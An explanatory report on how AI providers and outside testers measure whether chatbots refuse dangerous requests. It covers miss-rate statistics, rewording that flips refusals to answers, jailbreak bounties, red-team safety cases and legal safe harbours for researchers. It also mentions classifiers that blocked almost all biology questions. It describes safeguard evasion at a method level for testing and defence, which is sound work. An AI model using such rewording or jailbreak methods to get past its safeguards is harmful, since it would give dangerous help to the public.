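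OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations and reports a typical forecast error of a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, in the forecast for misuse of the search tool as a calculator. The researchers left out business, API and coding traffic, so the results provide little evidence about products that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

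These forecasts are also rates per message, but a miss rate is per dangerous request. Suppose 1 message in 100,000 is dangerous and the system answers 5% of those. A miss then occurs once in 2 million messages. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000, and it still relies on red teaming for those.

A provider could get a proper miss rate by picking out the dangerous requests and replaying only those, but it would rely mostly on its classifiers to find them. The collection would therefore be least likely to include requests that got past every safeguard, which are the ones the provider most needs to count.

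Replaying a stored dangerous request still runs it through the model, so the conclusion holds. But nobody has to write a new request, and any harmful answer stays inside the company. This is the best of the four objections in practice, because much of the necessary testing can happen without outside testers. However, outsiders then have to trust the provider's count.

### Harmless questions from a forbidden class

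Some systems block a whole subject, including questions whose answers would harm nobody. When Claude Fable 5 launched, its classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. A tester could have checked that block with questions from a school textbook, and a refusal would have been good evidence that the classifiers would also block plainly worded dangerous questions about biology.

An answer to a harmless textbook question counts as a miss only while the system is meant to block the whole subject. Now that Anthropic has loosened the block, such an answer shows only that the system allows textbook questions.

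Making the answer harmless can also remove the refusal that the tester wants to measure. For instance, multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects almost never trigger a refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct option about as often for questions it usually refused in open form as for questions it never refused. They also measured how closely the model's internal activity matched its usual pattern for refusals. For questions it usually refused, the match was 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for benign prompts.

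### Calibrating a substitute

A substitute for dangerous requests can become useful if someone first calibrates it against real ones. To do this, one group runs both on the same system and publishes how the results relate. Other testers can then use the substitute alone until the system changes.

Even an accurate substitute needs this check, because misses are rare. Suppose a system answers 10 of 1,000 dangerous requests, a miss rate of 1%, and a substitute predicts a miss for 95% of the requests the system answers but also for 5% of those it refuses. The substitute will predict about 59 misses, about 50 of them false, and the miss rate will appear to be 5.9%.

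A tester who knows the substitute's error rates can correct the result. If *o* is the share of requests reported as misses, *a* the share of real misses that the substitute reports and *b* the share of refusals that it wrongly reports as misses, then:

miss rate = (*o* − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)

Here the correction gives (0.059 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.01, the true rate. But it is very sensitive to *b*. If *b* were really 4%, the same 59 reports would imply a miss rate of about 2.1%, more than twice the true rate. Measuring *b* to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 dangerous requests that the system refuses. Calibration therefore doesn't reduce the number of dangerous requests the first group has to send, though it can let everyone else avoid sending any.

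Some substitutes, such as harmless stand-in rules, don't make a prediction about each dangerous request. To calibrate these substitutes, a group would have to test many systems and see whether the ones that break the stand-in rule most often also have the highest miss rates.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives a real example of calibration. Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private traffic, but they can download WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. The researchers had five OpenAI models write new answers to about 100,000 of these chats and compared the rates of bad answers with the rates in private traffic. The public chats predicted the private rates to within a factor of about 3 on average, and to within a factor of about 11 in 95% of cases. Errors were far larger for failures involving tools and long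 tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

An outside tester can now use WildChat with some idea of how wrong the result might be. The result can distinguish a common failure from a rare one, but not a miss rate of 1% from one of 2%. WildChat also isn't a safe set of prompts, because its users sent whatever they liked.

A calibration stops being valid when the model, the classifiers or the system prompt changes. Williams and colleagues show that a familiar test can quickly become less useful. OpenAI's usual safety tests reuse real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed substantially between models, these tests correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 7, about as often as a coin toss would. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted it correctly in 12.

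### How many requests a test needs

Suppose a system has a true miss rate of *p*, and a tester sends it *n* dangerous requests chosen at random. The chance that it declines all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is approximately the one given by the rule of three:

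*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

If a system declines all of 100 dangerous requests, the test rules out only miss rates above about 3%. As with false alarms, ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 3,000 requests without an error. Even a good system with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half that limit, would pass this test only about 22% of the time.

For *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, an early safety test, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) wrote 100 short English prompts that almost any chatbot should decline, with 20 each on suicide and self-harm, physical harm, illegal items, fraud and child abuse. They sent the prompts to 15 models, with and without a system prompt about safety, and three trained people judged each answer. Without the system prompt, Dolly v2 gave unsafe answers to 69 prompts, GPT-4 to one, and Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 13B to none.

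The test clearly identified the worst models but couldn't distinguish among the best. Claude 2.1's perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3%, and GPT-4's single failure is compatible with a rate of up to about 4.7%. Each area has only 20 prompts, so a perfect score in one is compatible with a miss rate of up to nearly 14%. Vidgen and colleagues warn that zero failures means only that the test found no risks. Some of the prompts ask for help finding child abuse material, so nobody should reuse the whole set.

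The bound also covers only requests like the ones in the sample. One researcher wrote the 100 prompts and colleagues revised them, so they are not a random sample of what dangerous users ask. They are also unusually blunt. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 ways of detecting harmful prompts. All of them scored above 91 out of 100 on this set, but none scored above 77 on ToxicChat, which comes from real conversations. Part of the gap arises because ToxicChat includes safe prompts, which a detector can wrongly flag.

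Rewording prompts can greatly change how often models refuse them. Mishra and colleagues used two groups of reworded prompts from the same public test set, and the median model refused 64.8% of one group and 4.7% of the other. The phrase search probably missed some refusals in both groups, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused most of 97 original prompts. Reworded versions produced 312 apparent changes from refusal to answer, although some may be scoring errors or come from prompts that were no longer harmful.

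Repeating prompts helps reveal which ones can fail, but sending 100 prompts 30 times each doesn't replace sending 3,000 different ones. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), raising the number of tries per prompt from 5 to 150 increased the number of prompts that had failed at least once with a Qwen model from 771 to 1,554. The overall share of unsafe answers hardly changed, rising from 7.50% to 7.54%. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three tries per prompt, because a single try with Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 tries for 92.5% of prompts.

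A statistical forecast can use a small sample of requests to estimate the risk from a much larger number. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each request would produce harmful output, instead of recording only whether it did. They took the ten highest probabilities in a sample, fitted a line to how quickly such high probabilities become rarer, and extended it to a much larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, the method needs dangerous requests from the same source as the ones it forecasts, and it assumes that attackers don't adapt. In most of the experiments, the researchers also had to specify a harmful answer in advance to measure its probability.

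These numbers affect who should send the dangerous requests. A provider, or a tester it has authorised, can send thousands and store the answers securely, but an ordinary user who sent 100 would risk losing their account and still learn little.

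## Who may send dangerous test requests and what protects them

Providers already allow some testers, including their own staff, contractors, government institutes and invited outsiders, to send dangerous requests. Anyone else who sends them depends for protection on the provider's tolerance and on laws mostly written before chatbots existed.

### How a provider arranges a test

The UK's AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of leading models and advises developers on testing their own. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (2025) set out a five-step plan. The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, who might attack them and what harm could follow. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence on how well they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and uses all this to argue that the safeguards are good enough.

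*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the plan to an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns attackers who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

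| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the dangerous requests | Specialists in the kind of harm concerned |
| Try to get them answered | Employees, contractors or outside users |
| Grade the answers | The developer |
| Estimate the risk to the public | The developer, using the specialists' judgements |

The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). This scale records partial answers better than a count of refusals. But to know what deserves a 1, a grader may need to see the unprotected model's answer to the same request, which could be the most harmful text in the test. The developer already has the unprotected model, so it can grade the answers without showing that text to the red team.

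The test requests can sometimes be milder. If a subject has too many routes to harm to test them all, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is unusually easy or close to legitimate work. The developer has to show that people who can't get help with this task probably couldn't get help with worse ones either. This substitute also needs calibrating, which according to the paper can be done with either experimental evidence or expert judgement.

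The red team's members should be more skilled than the attackers they represent and have at least the same resources. They earn money for getting past the safeguards and own no shares in the developer, since shares might tempt them to go easy on it. They also keep their accounts. When the system would have banned them in the main test, it notifies them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long a ban would delay an attacker, and experts estimate the effect of any illegal methods the testers can't try.

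The results show how long each tester took to get a given number of requests answered. From these, the developer estimates *E*(*r*), the extra time an attacker needs to get *r* answers despite the safeguards. If the attacker would make *Q* requests a day to an unprotected model, then:

*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

Here *p* is the attacker's chance of success after a given time. Suppose an attack takes 200 requests at 10 a day, or 20 days with an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards adds 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success, and many would give up first. The expected harm per year is:

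*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates *R* with the protected chatbot and again with no chatbot at all, and the difference is the harm that the chatbot adds. The paper's printed formula for the second case uses the unprotected chatbot's success curve, apparently by mistake.

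Testing continues after release, because many more people can then look for weaknesses. The imaginary developer promises to fix a dangerous weakness within a month. In one simulation, with settings chosen for illustration, the safeguards failed completely and the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, so a fix within a month would have come in time.

The method connects test results to real harm, which a miss rate alone can't do. Its weakness is that many of the inputs are expert guesses, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. It suits attacks that need many requests over several weeks and would be hard to apply where a few answers could do great damage.

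A developer that runs this whole process is still judging its own product, a problem that government testing partly solves. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of government-led tests of models' safeguards and capabilities. Governments can also contribute secret knowledge that companies lack, as the US nuclear agency did for Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

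### Bounties with set questions

A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. In July 2026, OpenAI turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. To win, a participant has to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of biology questions. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial success.

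Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must already have a ChatGPT account. If OpenAI accepts them, they sign a confidentiality agreement. The programme first covered GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July. OpenAI said it would tell participants about later changes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) describes the earlier version in more detail. Participants had to get answers to five set questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. The full reward, then $25,000, went only to the first person to succeed on all five. The confidentiality agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communication with OpenAI.

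With set questions, participants don't have to write their own dangerous requests, and OpenAI knows which harmful answers a successful test could produce. The confidentiality agreement limits who can see those answers, but it also limits what the public can learn. If OpenAI announced that nobody had won, outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards were strong or few capable people had tried. Even a full account of the results wouldn't give a miss rate, because participants look for the one method that works rather than sending a representative sample of dangerous requests.

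### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

Most researchers do not receive invitations to test AI systems. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that this was holding back public-interest research. Many of the paper's 23 authors had done such testing themselves.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. The paper withholds most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but it describes the case of an artist who found that Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist spent hundreds of dollars in total on replacement accounts, which were harder to open because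 the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

This is good evidence that suspensions happened, but it doesn't show how often, because the paper doesn't count suspensions or researchers who tested without trouble. It also describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. The artist's case is about copyright, so it reveals little about how a provider would treat someone testing requests about weapons.

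The effect on people who were never suspended may be larger. In informal discussions, researchers described choosing milder subjects or delaying publication because they didn't know what a company would tolerate. Many tested Meta's Llama models instead, which anyone can download and test without the risk of a company closing their account. Longpre and colleagues note that this sample is also skewed, because it leaves out people whom the risk deterred entirely.

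They also compared the policies of seven companies. The table shows part of that comparison as of early 2024, and several of the policies have changed since.

| Company and system | Researcher access | Bug bounty | Safe harbour | Explained its enforcement | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | Partial | Yes | Partial |
| Google, Gemini | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Partial | No | Partial | Yes | No |
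| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | No | No | No | Partial |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Yes | Yes | Partial | No | No |
| Midjourney, version 6 | No | No | No | No | Partial |
| Cohere, Command | Yes | No | Partial | No | No |

The paper's table lists no bug bounty for Anthropic, although its text includes Anthropic among the companies that had one. None of the seven companies had a full safe harbour. Anthropic and Meta protected only research into traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and each reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

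Under the proposal, companies would make two separate commitments. One is a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its published rules for reporting weaknesses. It would treat their work as authorised under US computer-crime law, waive any terms of service that forbid it, and say publicly that the researchers acted in good faith if someone else sued them. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith.

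A company that promises not to sue researchers can still close their accounts, so there is also a technical safe harbour. Under it, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. It would also offer appeals and have applications for access reviewed independently, and it couldn't restrict research merely because the results might embarrass it.

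Researchers would have duties in return:

- test only the systems that the rules cover
- report weaknesses promptly
- keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would be illegal
- avoid harming users or disrupting the service
- stop if they come across other people's private data, report it and delete their copies

An appendix describes how a company might recognise a real researcher. Before starting, the researcher registers their name, institution, API key (the code that identifies the account), research question, timetable and the forbidden subjects they plan to test. If the company's systems later flag the account, staff check that the institution is recognised, that the account's activity matches the registration, and that the researcher hasn't published a weakness too early. A researcher who still gets suspended can appeal,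 ideally to an independent reviewer who answers within about 30 days.

Registering test plans in advance would help distinguish testers from attackers, who can send the same words. A registered plan is harder to fake than an excuse offered after a suspension, and an institution can confirm that the tester works there. Registration wouldn't catch an attacker who is a university researcher, and staff might find it hard to judge whether a vague plan covers a particular request.

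Companies could also let universities or nonprofits approve researchers. These organisations would each have their own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Meta had already done something similar with social media data through the University of Michigan.

### What has changed since

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. OpenAI had already extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published the researchers' summary, called the scope of that change somewhat unclear. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its API if testers reported any harmful output, but made no explicit legal promise.

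Progress then seems to have slowed. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, reported in June that several companies would not change their policies until the government made them. The three researchers therefore asked Congress to protect AI safety research by law. They also wanted the Defense Department's planned bounty for AI models to pay for reports of unsafe behaviour as well as security flaws.

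OpenAI now has separate bounties for safety and security problems alongside the biology programme, so a tester has to check which one, if any, covers a planned test. A bounty for reporting flaws that let attackers steal passwords or expose data doesn't automatically permit a tester to ask for help with a weapon.

Some providers offer verified access, which gives approved professionals a version of a model with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1. This helps security specialists and biologists whose legitimate work keeps triggering refusals. It is much less useful for testing refusals, because that version's safeguards differ from those that protect the public.

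In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of protections that any organisation can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, it covers AI safety and unintended outputs as well as ordinary security flaws. This addresses the main gap that Longpre and colleagues found in 2024.

The protection depends on which companies have adopted the standard. Even if the company behind a product has adopted it, a tester needs to find out whether the provider of the underlying model has too.

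Whether a tester acted in good faith can also be disputed. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, which describes the company's older standard for security research, excludes research done for extortion and advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. If the two sides disagree, they are supposed to look to common practice in security research. Practice in AI safety testing is less settled, particularly on how many dangerous requests a tester may send and how to store the answers.

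### Hacking and copyright law in the United States

Two US laws worry testers most. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer. A provider could argue that a tester who used a chatbot in a forbidden way had exceeded their permission, though Longpre and colleagues note that applying the law to attacks on AI models is complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a chatbot's safeguards might count as such measures.

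Both laws can also lead to criminal charges, which no company can waive. In 2022, the Justice Department said prosecutors should not charge people under the hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy lowers the risk of prosecution for researchers looking for security flaws, but it isn't clear that getting a chatbot to write something harmful counts as finding one. The policy also doesn't prevent a provider from suing.

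Every three years, the Librarian of Congress considers exemptions to the copyright law on the advice of the US Copyright Office. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to allow research into bias in generative AI. Longpre, Kapoor and Klyman supported an exemption that would also cover research on safety and trustworthiness. Klyman and colleagues report that Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section also endorsed the idea.

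The Librarian denied the exemption in October 2024. The Copyright Office recognised the value of the research, but concluded that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. An exemption would not have stopped a provider from suspending an account. Klyman and colleagues had warned before the decision that researchers would still face the hacking law even with an exemption. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

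So an exemption would have helped less than the attention it received might suggest. In practice, a provider's promise not to suspend the account protects someone testing refusals more, because a company can suspend an account much more easily than it can win a lawsuit.

### Sexual images and the UK's authorised testers

Testing whether a model will produce child sexual abuse imagery can be a crime even if the provider agrees to the test. US federal law prohibits producing and possessing such imagery, including computer-generated pictures that look like photographs of real children. A tester who gets an image generator to produce such a picture therefore has illegal material on their computer. The Justice Department's policy on security research does not protect the tester, because it concerns the hacking law. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments create safe harbours for testing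 illegal content, and warned that it might take legislation to guarantee them.

A UK Parliament memorandum explains that without such tests, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked. Meanwhile, reports of AI-generated abuse material to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

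Since 29 June 2026, the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed the government to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against certain criminal charges. The tests must investigate whether a technology was made, or could be used, to create prohibited material. The government has named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

The original bill covered only tools for making child abuse images. In November 2025, the government extended the plan to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The final list of offences also includes possessing a manual on child abuse, sending indecent messages over a public network, and requesting a fake intimate image of an adult. For that last offence, the request alone can break the law, even if the image generator refuses.

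The Act leaves most of the details to the regulations, which can set conditions and fees, let the government suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and make it an offence to break the conditions. A researcher has no defence until the regulations provide one and the government has authorised that researcher to carry out the tests.

Even an authorised tester would have only limited protection. The list covers only sexual and obscene material, so it would not protect someone testing requests about explosives or computer break-ins. It also applies only to offences under UK law, so a tester whose requests or images pass through other countries could still face charges there. The provider could also suspend the tester's account unless it had agreed to the test.

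The same Act will make it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool designed to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence is not yet in force. Once it is, the planned defence could matter to people who examine such tools, as well as to those who test ordinary image generators.

The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to go further. The provisions on authorised testing permit testing but don't require any developer to apply for authorisation.

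A tester who wants to know whether an image generator's safeguards work on this subject should leave the question to an organisation with legal authority to investigate it.

### Approved access or open protection

Companies that choose their testers can favour friendly ones. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join its programmes. Some applicants to companies' programmes never received an answer. A company with few staff and many applications could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't prove favouritism. But a company has an interest in avoiding critics, and outsiders can't check its choices if it never explains them.

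A company's choice of testers also affects the evidence that reaches the public. Suppose ten equally skilled teams could test a chatbot, and two of them would find a serious weakness. If the company invites only the other eight, its report that outside experts found nothing serious will be true but misleading. Confidentiality agreements make such selection harder to detect.

The opposite worry is that a general promise of protection would help attackers, who could call themselves researchers. Klyman and colleagues reply that safety testing creates no additional risk. They argue that hostile governments will look for the same weaknesses anyway, and that a safe harbour protects only people who follow strict rules.

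That reply works better for the legal safe harbour than for the technical one. Fear of a lawsuit over terms of service is unlikely to stop someone planning a biological attack, so promising not to sue honest researchers gives an attacker very little. Keeping a flagged account open is riskier, because if the company later discovers that the person was lying, it can withdraw the protection but can't take back the answers. In ordinary software security, a company can repair a reported flaw, but a detailed answer about a weapon stays useful after the company has fixed the safeguard.

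Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal needs a fuller response to such objections and more evidence about its effects. In the meantime, a reasonable compromise would be for companies to promise not to sue any good-faith researcher, and to protect accounts used for registered tests of most subjects. For the few subjects where a single answer could contribute to mass harm, companies could keep the fixed questions and confidentiality of a bounty, but let an independent body choose some participants and publish how many took part and how many succeeded.

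### Testing without permission

Registration would still favour people at recognised institutions. A freelance journalist might not qualify, and even a staff journalist at a large newspaper may not want to tell a company about an investigation in advance. Campaign groups have the same difficulty. A company that knows which account belongs to a critic could treat that account differently, and the test would no longer show what the public gets.

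Companies have sometimes responded to such investigations with legal arguments or threats. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. After people studied whether Midjourney copied existing images, the company added penalties to its terms, including suspension and possible legal action. Both disputes are about copyright, where the company may owe money if the tester is right, so they don't show how companies would respond to a careful report about dangerous requests that their safeguards missed.

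Public-interest testers can often avoid the problem by choosing harmless requests, as the Oversight Board mostly did in its 2026 audit of political speech.

A journalist investigating whether a chatbot helps people plan violence can't easily avoid sending dangerous requests. Without permission, the journalist risks losing the account and even being reported to the police. A dated protocol and an editor who can vouch for the work would help afterwards, but neither gives the journalist a right to continue. The journalist could instead ask an authorised tester to run the requests and publish the results, if the tester's agreement allows it.
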